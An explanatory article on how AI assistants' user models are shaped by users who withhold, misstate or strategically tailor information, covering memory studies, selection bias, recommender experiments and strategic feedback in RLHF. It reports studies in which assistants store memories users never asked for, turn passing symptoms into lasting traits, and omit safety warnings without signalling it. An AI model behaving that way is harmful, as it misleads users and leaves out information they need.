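# How personal assistants learn from users who hide or misstate things about themselves

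## How an assistant learns about its user, and what a false or missing answer does

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from text to produce text. Many assistants now keep information about their users. An assistant's *user model* is everything it has stored or inferred about a user and acts on. This can include the user's tastes, home town, illnesses, estimated age or likely state of mind. The user model shapes the help a user gets, such as recipes without meat for a vegetarian. It also helps determine when safety measures apply, such as whether an account gets the restrictions meant for children.

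Most of this information comes from users, who know they are providing it. Someone who expects a company, a parent or an official to use an answer against them may withhold it or give a false one. Others choose what to say or click based on what the system will later do with it, which economists call *strategic behaviour*. The assistant then learns from a record with missing and false entries, and the users who answered honestly may be a poor guide to those who did not.

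### What goes into a user model

The simplest way for an assistant to learn about its user is for the user to state a fact and ask the assistant to remember it. ChatGPT's memory began this way in April 2024, with a list of "saved memories" that the system wrote during a conversation, mostly on a strong cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added a background process that goes through past chats and writes a summary of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a more capable version in June 2026, says the process should pick up implicit preferences. For example, a user who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions without asking for them. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of information about the user.

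*PersistBench* (2026), a test of when assistants ought to forget, treats memory as a set of short statements about the user, such as "User is vegetarian." When the user opens a new session with a question, the software puts these statements in front of the question, and the language model answers the combined text. The statements can affect the answers without any change to the model itself, because the software adds them again each time.

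Users seldom ask for these memory entries. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from donated chat histories and found that users had explicitly requested only 4 percent of them. 52 percent of the entries had psychological content, such as a goal or a fear. Similarly, Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that the system had started over 95 percent of the entries. Both teams identified requests by words like "remember" or "save", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently, but hardly enough to change the result. A more serious limitation is that every participant had agreed to hand over a full chat history, so the samples probably include few people with something to hide.

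To check the entries' accuracy, Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each one with the user's history. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported, though some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that the model did not see. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana," ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana," which is a reasonable guess but wrong if the user was choosing music for someone else. Zaman and Hoque found a more serious inference of this kind, in which passing symptoms became lasting diagnostic traits.

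An assistant can also learn from ratings and choices. When a user scores an answer or picks one of two, developers can use the result to train the model for everybody or to estimate what this user likes. An assistant can also infer preferences it never asked about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The system then asks a new user up to five questions. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is of a given type, multiplying the old probability by the chance that such a user would give that answer, then rescaling so the probabilities of all types add up to one. This changes its predictions for every question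 it hasn't yet asked. With simulated users, the final responses matched 80.8 percent of preferences, compared with 68.5 percent for a system trained by trial and error.

The assistant uses each answer to predict the user's other preferences, so one false answer shifts all of those predictions. If the resulting profile later joins the training data, it also shifts predictions for other users. The simplest version of the system accounts for random noise in answers, but not for users who deliberately distort them.

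### Errors that stay

A false entry can remain in an assistant's memory after the conversation stops showing any sign of it. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed 144 conversations of 15 turns each, planted one false statement in the assistant's third reply, and tracked it over the next twelve turns. They ran each conversation in four versions, in which the error reached the memory, the simulated user's next question, both, or neither. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the memory from the effect of the conversation's course.

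One turn later, the error had raised the share of ordinary replies containing it by 58 and 64 percentage points in the two models tested. After twelve turns, the figures were 4 and 7 points. The error had nearly disappeared from the replies, but traces lasted longer in the memory, where a direct question could still bring it out. Restoring the correct dialogue partway through removed 27.5 percent of the remaining effect, restoring the correct memory removed 70.2 percent, and restoring both removed 98.3 percent. The models were small, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the error had reached the memory, so the experiment measures how long a stored error lasts but not how often errors get stored. The planted errors were also the assistant's own rather than a user's, although a user's false statement is the same kind of text once it is in memory.

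Whether an error lasts also depends on how the assistant stores its memories. In the same experiment, errors faded when the software kept rewriting a single summary and persisted when it kept each exchange as a separate entry. Rewriting does not always remove errors, however. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a "self-consistency bias", in which a false claim survives repeated rewriting. New evidence does not reliably displace an old entry either. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 cases in which a later remark makes an earlier fact obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball, then asks for a commuting plan. The best model in that spring's test, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2 percent of the questions correctly.

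The user is best placed to notice a mistake. ChatGPT lets users correct or delete what it has remembered, but OpenAI says that the summary users see leaves things out and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. This safeguard fails for deliberate falsehoods because the user who could correct the entry supplied it on purpose.

A single remembered entry about a user can make an assistant leave out critical information. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to run a generator, and the answer must mention carbon monoxide. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that dropped at least one critical point from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 12 percent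 for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78 and 96 percent of the answers with such an omission gave no sign that anything was missing. Inferred entries had a smaller effect. After a user remarked in an unrelated chat on being anxious and hopeless with numbers, the models nearly always recorded it as a general trait, and four of the five then dropped critical points more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Part of that rise came from having had an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear for only one model. An entry can cause omissions even if the user was telling the truth. A user who once typed "keep it short" to escape a lecture meant it that evening, but the assistant may later apply it to a question about a generator and leave out the carbon monoxide warning.

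### Silence, falsehood and honest error

Suppose a user drinks a bottle of wine a night, and an assistant asks about alcohol. The user may skip the question. This is *withholding*, which means giving no answer or leaving out something relevant, and it leaves a gap in the record. Or the user may answer "hardly at all", knowing this is false. This is *misreporting*, which means giving a false answer or acting against one's real preference, and it puts a wrong entry in the record. Another user who drinks as much may give the same answer and believe it. The two records would look identical, but only the user who knew the answer was false would respond to better incentives or stronger privacy. *MemGuard* (2026), a study of contaminated memory, classifies gaps and wrong entries by what happened in the software. It separates information that never reached the memory from information that the system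 stored incorrectly or failed to update.

People make honest mistakes about themselves often enough to confuse any search for liars. The best recent evidence comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about seven attributes of an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated responses from 21 models. The analysis compares answers to the same message from the same person, so differences in how generously people rate or how easy their questions are don't affect the comparison.

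Chen and colleagues estimated how many rating points each measurable feature of a text earned, and let that weight vary with the person's stated priorities:

weight of feature *k* for person *i* = β*ₖ* + γ*ₖ* × (importance that *i* gave to the matching attribute, relative to *i*'s other ratings).

If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. Its average over the seven attributes was 0.09 rating points (standard error 0.08, p = 0.30), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Answer length, which was not mentioned in the survey, had the largest weight of any feature, with answers one standard deviation longer rated 5.56 points higher.

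The participants seem to have known what they wanted and reported it sincerely, but in terms of their impressions, while the text features measured something else. When Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with *other participants'* impressions of each model, people's stated priorities did correspond to their ratings. People who put factuality first gave relatively higher scores to models that others found factual. The average coefficient was 0.93, against 0.08 for the text features estimated in the same way, though the researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may come from averaging over many raters. Readers also found longer answers more factual, which may be why longer answers were rated higher. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight.

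A clash between what users say and what they reward is therefore weak evidence to an assistant that they are misreporting. Knowing about the individual also helped little in practice. A model of the average participant put 65.8 percent of answer pairs in the right order. Adding the best personal information improved that by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved it by 1.11. The data had a median of six conversations per person and answers from 2023, so little can be concluded from them about an assistant that has years of chats to draw on.

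### Divided loyalty

Users have more reason to withhold information when an assistant has *divided loyalty*, meaning that it also serves its developer, advertisers, the user's parents or the state. ChatGPT, for example, now carries advertising. OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. If a user leaves ad personalisation and the relevant setting on, the past chats and memory that tailor ChatGPT's answers can also help select the ads, which earn OpenAI money.

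OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems and do not influence answers, that advertisers receive only aggregate figures and never the chats, that no ads appear near conversations about health or politics, and that users can switch personalisation off. Even if OpenAI keeps these promises, a user deciding whether to mention a debt or a pregnancy now has to consider that the remark might be used to choose ads as well as to help the assistant answer. A user who doubts the promises has a reason to say nothing, and what OpenAI actually does may not affect that decision.

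### A thousand users and one sensitive question

An invented example shows how missing and false answers each affect an assistant's record of its users. The assistant asks 1,000 users whether they have some sensitive trait, and 200 of them actually have it. At first nobody lies, but many decline to answer.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 60 | 0 | 140 | 200 |
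| Do not have it | 0 | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| All users | 60 | 720 | 220 | 1,000 |

Suppose an assistant asks 1,000 users whether they have a trait that 20 percent of them have, and 70 percent of those with the trait don't answer, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Of the 780 who answer, 60 say "yes", which suggests a rate of only 7.7 percent. This is *selection bias*, the error that arises when the people who supply data differ systematically from those who don't. The answers are *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. As a result, 64 percent of the silent users have the trait. If both groups had stayed silent at the same rate, the estimate would have been 20 percent. Asking a million users instead of a thousand would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower margin of error.

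Still, the developer can see that 220 answers are missing. The true rate is between 6 percent, if none of those users had the trait, and 28 percent, if all of them did. Statisticians can narrow this range with further assumptions or outside information about the users who didn't answer.

If the 140 users say "no" instead of staying silent, the record looks better because 92 percent of users have answered, up from 78 percent. But 140 of the 860 "no" labels, or 16 percent, are false, and nothing in the record marks them. The suggested rate falls to 6.5 percent. With only 80 users now silent, the same cautious calculation gives a range of 6 to 14 percent, which does not include the true rate.

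False labels also mislead a program trained on them. If a pattern of use, such as chatting at certain hours, were found in every user with the trait and in nobody else, then in the version with gaps, all 60 users with the pattern who answered would have said "yes". A program trained on those answers would learn the right rule and could apply it to the 140 silent users. In the version with lies, only 60 of the 200 users with the pattern said "yes", so the program would learn that the pattern means a 30 percent chance of the trait. If it flags only people whose chance is above 50 percent, it flags nobody. Real patterns never match a trait this exactly, and if the 60 who answer behave differently from the 140 who don't, gaps will distort the rule too.

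Two measures describe how well a test or monitor works. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases it catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the trait whom it wrongly flags. A test that catches 160 of the 200 people with the trait and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 without it has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Calculating either figure requires knowing who has the trait. Suppose the developer checks this test against the version with lies, and the test works equally well on people who lied. It correctly flags 112 of the 140 liars and wrongly flags 72 of the 720 people who truthfully said "no". The developer counts all 184 as mistakes among the 860 people who said "no" and gets a false-positive rate of 21 percent, more than double the real one. Tuning the test to lower that number would make it overlook people who lied.

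Any attempt to find the 140 reduces privacy. *Intrusion* is this added loss of privacy, and it can take four forms. The developer could collect more data by demanding a document from all 1,000 users, infer more by running the test over everyone's chats, inform more people by passing the flagged names to a reviewer or a relative, or impose heavier consequences by restricting the flagged accounts. A remedy may do several of these at once. The test above would flag 240 people, 80 of whom do not have the trait. Users can also anticipate a remedy. If silence starts to attract scrutiny, "no" becomes the safer answer, and the developer gets a false answer it cannot detect in place of a visible gap.

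## Listeners and players who act differently because a system is learning from them

People adapt to a learning system even when they have nothing sensitive to hide. A listener who enjoys a song may not press "like" because they don't want a week of similar songs. TikTok users have changed how they scroll after learning that scrolling shapes their feed, and Uber drivers have adjusted which rides they accept and cancel in response to changes in Uber's algorithm. The TikTok and Uber examples come from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), a mathematical study of this behaviour.

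Recommender systems choose songs, videos or posts for a user based on past behaviour. Their developers usually assume that users don't change how they act because the system is learning from them. They treat a click as a reaction to the item alone, and therefore as evidence of a taste that the user would show under any algorithm. An assistant that learns from ratings relies on the same assumption.

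### Naive and strategic users

A *naive* user responds to each item in whatever way is best at that moment. A *strategic* user also considers how the response will change later recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, write U(*z*, *b*) for the value a user gets from responding to item *z* with behaviour *b*, and describe the two users like this:

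- Naive: in each round *t*, choose the *bₜ* that makes U(*zₜ*, *bₜ*) as large as possible.
- Strategic: choose a way of responding that makes the expected total U(*z*₁, *b*₁) + U(*z*₂, *b*₂) + … + U(*z*_T, *b*_T) as large as possible, knowing that each response affects which items come next.

Suppose watching a cat video is worth 3 points to a user and skipping it is worth nothing. The user believes that watching will bring ten more cat videos worth 1 point each, while skipping will bring ten varied videos worth 2 points each. Watching gives 3 + 10 = 13 points and skipping gives 20, so a strategic user skips a video they would enjoy. If only one more video were coming, watching would give 4 points and skipping 2, so the same user would watch.

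A strategic user's choice depends on what they believe about the algorithm, whether or not the belief is correct. Researchers can therefore detect strategic behaviour without knowing anybody's real tastes. Changing what people believe about the algorithm, or whether they expect to receive its recommendations later, should alter the behaviour of strategic users but not of naive ones.

### The music-player experiment

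Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player drew songs at random from 196 chart songs, so participants' actions did not affect which songs it chose. On a real platform, people with different beliefs would soon hear different songs, and researchers could not tell whether the beliefs or the songs had changed their behaviour.

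The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general public likes. Before the second session, they also divided participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to *dwell time*, meaning how long they stayed with each song. They gave the third group no such information.

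The table compares the two informed groups with the uninformed one, and people who expected recommendations with people who did not.

| | Told that likes count | Told that dwell time counts | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear effect | no clear effect | +3.0 |
| Clicks on other controls | no clear effect | no clear effect | +6.9 |
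| Average dwell time | no clear effect | no clear effect | about 18% shorter |
| Variation in dwell time | smaller, not significant | larger, not significant | about 26% smaller |

Participants who thought likes counted rated an average of 11.7 songs, against 6.4 for those who thought dwell time counted. The paper's abstract gives this as a 1.9-fold difference, though the averages imply 1.8. The evidence on dwell time is weaker. A strategic listener who thinks it counts should stay longer with songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, which would increase the variation in dwell time without necessarily changing the average. The variation did increase, but the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People who expected recommendations moved through songs faster, apparently to rate more of them.

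Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call an *experimenter demand effect*. Telling people that likes count comes close to asking them to use the like button. Cen and colleagues reply that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they were unlikely to guess that the promise of recommendations was part of the test. That promise also increased clicks on controls that no instruction had mentioned. Participants under 35 responded to it with 5.6 extra quick skips, compared with 1.3 among older people, and a general wish to please would not obviously produce that difference. Frequent Spotify users, who presumably care more about good recommendations, added 4.7 ratings when they expected recommendations, while occasional users added 1.5.

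These arguments explain the effect of the promised recommendations better than the effect of the information about the algorithm. If listeners were shaping their own future music, learning that likes count should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to train an algorithm. Alternatively, people who thought they were contributing to a study of public taste may have wanted it to record their tastes accurately, and so used whichever signal the researchers had named.

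Much of this behaviour involves no deception. A listener who rates more songs gives the system more information. The experiment cannot show whether any particular "like" was false, but some participants described misreporting in the survey afterwards. One had liked a Blink-182 song they hated to hear more punk. Another avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones would not fill their feed, and a third liked and disliked YouTube videos against their own taste to stay unpredictable. Some people withheld information by using private browsing or separate accounts.

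About 47 percent of participants described behaving strategically on real platforms, 28 percent did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough. The question included two examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47 percent is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

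### Why data from one algorithm mispredict another

Cen and colleagues (2023) work out what happens to a service that learns from strategic users. In their main example, a film service assumes that every user is a horror fan, a comedy fan or someone who clicks on anything. The service gains a point from every click. The user gains a point by clicking on a film they like, loses one by clicking on a film they dislike, and gets nothing by ignoring it.

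In an invented example, a user likes 80 of the service's 100 horror films and 10 of its 100 comedies. If the user clicks on everything they like, the comedy clicks rule out "horror fan", so the service classifies them as someone who "clicks on anything" and makes half its recommendations comedies. The user likes 45 out of 100 recommendations. If the user ignores every comedy instead, the service classifies them as a horror fan and recommends horror 99 percent of the time. The user then likes about 79 out of 100.

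The service also gains, with 79 clicks instead of 45. Cen and colleagues prove that in this example a strategic user never leaves the service worse off than a naive one, as long as the algorithm stays the same. More generally, strategic behaviour helps the service when its interests are close enough to the user's, because a user who knows how the system will misread them can compensate for its mistakes.

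Problems arise when the service uses the same data for another purpose. Suppose another user likes 60 of the 100 horror films and 50 of the 100 comedies but clicks only on horror because this gives them a slightly better feed. The service is considering a filter for offensive films that would remove 50 of the horror films this user likes and the 50 comedies they dislike. The user has clicked on 60 percent of horror films and no comedies, so the service predicts about 60 clicks per 100 recommendations after the change. But the user likes only 10 of the 50 remaining horror films and all 50 remaining comedies. The user then starts clicking only on comedies, and once the service has learned this, nearly every recommendation gets a click.

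Cen and colleagues prove that a service can even predict that a change to its algorithm will lose clicks when it would gain them. Under some technical conditions, the error can be almost as large as possible even if the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one and the service can represent almost any pattern of behaviour. This is because a tiny change in the algorithm can make a different pretence the best one, and the user then switches to it completely. With naive users, the service can make the error as small as it likes by using a more detailed set of user types.

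A more detailed set of user types can backfire when users are strategic. If the service adds a type that resembles the user's pretence more closely but comes with worse recommendations, the user has to distort their behaviour further to avoid being assigned to it. Developers who respond to misleading data by building a better user model may therefore get more misleading data.

### Giving users less reason to pretend

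A company might instead track something users don't think to control, such as how quickly they scroll past a post. Cen and colleagues expect users to find out and start controlling their scrolling too. Tracking it is also intrusive, because the company infers users' tastes from behaviour they didn't mean to communicate anything by.

Cen and colleagues call a service *κ-trustworthy* if users cannot gain by behaving strategically and a naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ (the Greek letter kappa). Without the second condition, a service that recommended only videos everybody hates would qualify, since no behaviour would improve the feed.

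They propose two ways to get closer to this. First, a service can offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. Someone shopping for a special occasion could then choose a suitable feed instead of avoiding clicks that might affect their everyday recommendations. This lets users supply context that the service would otherwise have to infer. Second, the service can make it easy for users to report that it has misunderstood them, which requires collecting somewhat more data. Neither paper tests these proposals on real users.

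People with unusual tastes have a particular reason to misreport them, because the user types a system relies on mostly describe other people. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models such behaviour. In Cen and colleagues' summary of the result, users can end up exaggerating how they differ from people with other tastes, which affects minorities in particular. For example, someone who loves Georgian choral music might skip a hit they also enjoy, because most people who play it want more hits. The system would then wrongly record that they dislike popular music.

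### Paying to make an AI fairer

Listeners who shape their recommendations stand to benefit from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people also change their behaviour when they have nothing to gain. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing, so a player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

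Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people, but this made no difference. In the first experiment, with 213 participants, the researchers told about half that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but no more of the fairer ones. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group.

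Participants gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if more money were involved. Money can also lead people to distort data, as when researchers paid phone users in Kenya to mislead an algorithm.

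*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the work, describes similar results when participants were told that nobody in the study would face the AI. During training, a webcam icon reminded participants that an AI was learning from them, which might have made them feel watched. The effect remained when the researchers removed the icon in one experiment, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

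A follow-up suggests that these results reflect an intuition about fairness more than concern for how an AI treats others. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool changed the AI's role, so that it would later respond to offers made by the participants or by other people. An AI that had learned to accept low offers would let the proposer keep more money, so participants training an AI for their own use could earn more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers. They still rejected them, which suggests that they were not mainly calculating the consequences. Kool had raised this possibility in the press release, saying that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences."

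A strategic user in Cen and colleagues' model behaves differently. A developer who assumed that people training an AI were maximising their earnings would expect them to accept more unfair offers than they do, and would correct the data in the wrong direction.

Participants in the 2024 study who returned two or three days later kept playing as they had when training an AI, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer doing so. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, but over a few days a wish to be consistent could produce the same behaviour. Either way, a developer can't assume that people will return to their ordinary behaviour as soon as the system stops learning from them.

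People who change their behavior with good intentions can still train a poor model. Treiman gave the example of people who drive unusually carefully because they are training a self-driving car. The car might then cause accidents because it has learned to stop at yellow lights in a city where other drivers routinely run them.

### Exaggeration in a shared model

The players in these experiments mostly pushed the AI in the same direction. But when users disagree and their answers train one shared model, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an assistant has one setting for how formally it writes, and the developer sets it to the average of what three users request. Ana's ideal value is 2, Ben's is 5 and Chloe's is 8. If all three are honest, the setting is 5, but if Chloe reports 17 instead, the average becomes (2 + 5 + 17) / 3 = 8, her ideal value.

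Ana can respond by reporting −16, which brings the average down to 2, and Chloe can then raise her number again. Limiting reports to a scale from 0 to 10 stops this escalation but not the exaggeration. Ana reports 0, Chloe reports 10, and the average returns to 5. The shared setting is the same as if everyone had been honest, but the assistant's records wrongly show that Ana and Chloe have extreme tastes. If the developer later uses those records to personalise answers, both will get the wrong style.

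Using the median, or middle value, removes this incentive. With reports of 2, 5 and 17, the median is still 5. Chloe cannot raise it, because any report above 5 leaves it unchanged and any report below 5 lowers it. Ana likewise cannot lower it, and Ben already has his ideal. A rule under which nobody can gain by reporting falsely is called *strategyproof* or *incentive-compatible*. The median is strategyproof when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers values closer to their own ideal.

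Using the median also has drawbacks. If two users want 0 and one wants 9, the median is 0 and the third user's wishes have no effect, while the average of honest answers is 3. If each user's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, the total is 81 under the median and 54 under the average, so protection against lying makes users 50 percent more dissatisfied overall. If dissatisfaction grows in direct proportion to distance, the median is better, with a total of 9 against 12.

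The median also works only if each person reports once. If Chloe opens two extra accounts, the reports become 2, 5, 8, 8 and 8, and the median is 8. To prevent this, the developer has to check who is behind each account, which is more intrusive than collecting the preference itself.

### Strategic feedback in training language models

Developers of language models face the same problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a program called a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their choices. It recommends rules for combining choices that are harder to manipulate than "Borda-like averaging",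 which roughly means scoring each answer by how many comparisons it wins.

An invented example shows how annotators could exploit such scoring. Five annotators compare answers A, B and C. Three prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to A and A to C. Across all the comparisons, A wins 8 times, B wins 7 times and C never wins. If the two who favour B falsely report that C is better than A, A's wins fall to 6 and C gets 2, so B comes first with 7. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, warns that later training can amplify biases in the preference data, so a small shift in the scores may have a larger effect on what the model writes.

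One alternative, called a *Condorcet* rule, is to choose the answer that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. A still beats both B and C by three votes to two, so this lie fails, but others can succeed. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, letting one person decide is the only strategyproof rule when there are at least three possible outcomes, people may rank them in any order, and the rule involves no chance. The median avoids this result only because it assumes limits on what people can prefer.

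Developers can also accept a rule that limits the gains from lying without eliminating them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Kleine Buening and colleagues, defines a training method as strategyproof if no annotator can gain by labelling according to false preferences, whatever data the others provide. The method is *ε-strategyproof* if an annotator can gain at most a small amount, ε (epsilon), by doing so. To measure how much this protection reduces users' welfare, the paper compares their average welfare under the trained model with the highest average any model could achieve. The comparison is necessary because a method that ignores all feedback is perfectly strategyproof but might produce a model that pleases nobody.

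*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests two further defences, drawing on work that includes a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Developers can model the differences between annotators explicitly, so that nobody can exploit the average. They can also ask for more informative labels, for example by letting annotators give a third response instead of only choosing between two answers. These labels take annotators more time and can reveal more about them.

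A developer can also avoid the conflict by training a separate reward model for each group or user, an approach that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* covers. If Chloe's answers affect only her own assistant, she can report 8 and get 8. But the developer then has to keep a more detailed record of her, and one person usually provides too little data to learn much from. In the PRISM conversations, personal information barely improved predictions of which answers people would prefer. An assistant that fills the gaps with other people's preferences, as Bose and colleagues' system does, can again mistake Chloe for someone else, which may give her a reason to mislead even an assistant designed only to help her.

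## Why a user may gain by misleading an assistant that wants only to help

Economists usually explain lying by a conflict of interest, such as the one between a shopper and a seller who wants to know how much the shopper would pay. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) shows that a user can sometimes gain by lying even without such a conflict, although we would expect an assistant with a false picture of the user to give worse help. In the paper's model, a "statistician", who represents an automated system, chooses an action for a user based on other people's data and the user's answer to one question. The statistician wants only to predict what suits the user, but a routine statistical precaution can make lying the user's better choice.

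### Leaving out weak characteristics

Suppose an assistant decides how many reminders to send each user per day. It asks whether the user works nights, because night workers may need a different number. It estimates the difference from data on other people, but the data contain errors, and in a small sample the difference may be due to chance. Statisticians therefore set a *penalty* for using a characteristic and leave it out unless it improves the fit to the data by at least that much. This form of *model selection* guards against *overfitting*, which means treating chance patterns in the sample as real. If the assistant leaves out night work, it sends everyone the same number of reminders, and the user's answer has no effect.

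In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, the user's loss is the square of the difference between what they get and what would suit them best. The statistician's procedure is incentive-compatible if no lie lowers the expected loss:

E[(f̂(*x*) − f(*x*))²] ≤ E[(f̂(*r*) − f(*x*))²]

Here *x* is the true answer, *r* is any answer the user might give, f(*x*) is the ideal number of reminders, and f̂(*r*) is the number the assistant chooses after hearing *r*. E is the average over all the errors the data might contain. The inequality must hold for every f, so that honesty is best whatever the user believes about the effect of night work. Eliaz and Spiegler also define a weaker version, in which honesty only has to be best for a user with particular beliefs.

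Few users would think in these terms, but they can still delete their cookies and see whether the recommendations improve, or pay a firm for advice, as websites pay for help with search rankings.

### When denying a trait pays

Suppose the ideal number of reminders is 5 for day workers and 6 for night workers, so the true effect of night work is 1. The assistant has data on one day worker and one night worker. Each observation is 1 too low with probability 3/4 or 3 too high with probability 1/4, so the average error is zero. Including night work carries a penalty of 8 and improves the fit by half the square of its estimated effect, so the assistant includes it only if the estimate is 4 or more, or -4 or less.

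| Day worker observed | Night worker observed | Probability | Estimated effect | Reminders if the user says "yes" | Reminders if the user says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 9/16 | 1 (left out) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 1/16 | 1 (left out) | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 3/16 | −3 (left out) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 3/16 | 5 (used) | 9 | 4 |

The user's answer matters only when the estimate is 5. A night worker who tells the truth then gets 9 reminders, which is 3 too many, for a squared error of 9. One who denies working nights gets 4, which is 2 too few, for a squared error of 4. Across all estimates, lying lowers a night worker's expected squared error from 3.39 to 2.45. Day workers have no reason to lie, since they get 4 reminders if they tell the truth and 9 if they falsely say "yes". If all users acted in their own interest, everyone would say "no", and the assistant would have no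 record of any night workers.

A user should choose an answer as if it will matter, because otherwise the choice makes no difference. Eliaz and Spiegler call the case in which the answer matters the *pivotal event*, and they compare the problem to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, an assistant that uses a characteristic only when its estimated effect is large tends to use it when the estimate is too large.

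The problem arises only when the data contain errors and there is a penalty. If the data contained no errors, honesty would be best. Without a penalty, a night worker's expected squared error would be 3 for telling the truth and 4 for lying. The developer still has a good reason for the penalty, because it cuts an honest day worker's expected squared error from 3 to 1.5, though it raises an honest night worker's from 3 to 3.4.

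### Skewed errors and larger samples

An exaggerated estimate alone is not enough to make lying beneficial to the user. When the estimate is 5, the user can get either 4 or 9 reminders, and the midpoint is 6.5. A night worker's ideal of 6 is below the midpoint, so it is closer to 4 than to 9. The midpoint is 1 too high because the errors are skewed, with +3 in one observation and −1 in the other.

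Now suppose each observation is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The assistant again uses night work only when the estimate is 5, but the observations behind it are now 3 and 8. Their midpoint is 5.5, so 6 is closer to 8 than to 3. Telling the truth gives a squared error of 4, and lying gives 9. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that honesty is always best when there is one characteristic and the errors are symmetric. The estimate may still be too large, but the midpoint is right on average.

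More data don't necessarily solve the problem. If the penalty per observation stays the same as the sample grows, then with this kind of skewed error lying still pays in the limit whenever

true effect < *c* / (√(2*c*) + 2*d* / (*d* − 1)),

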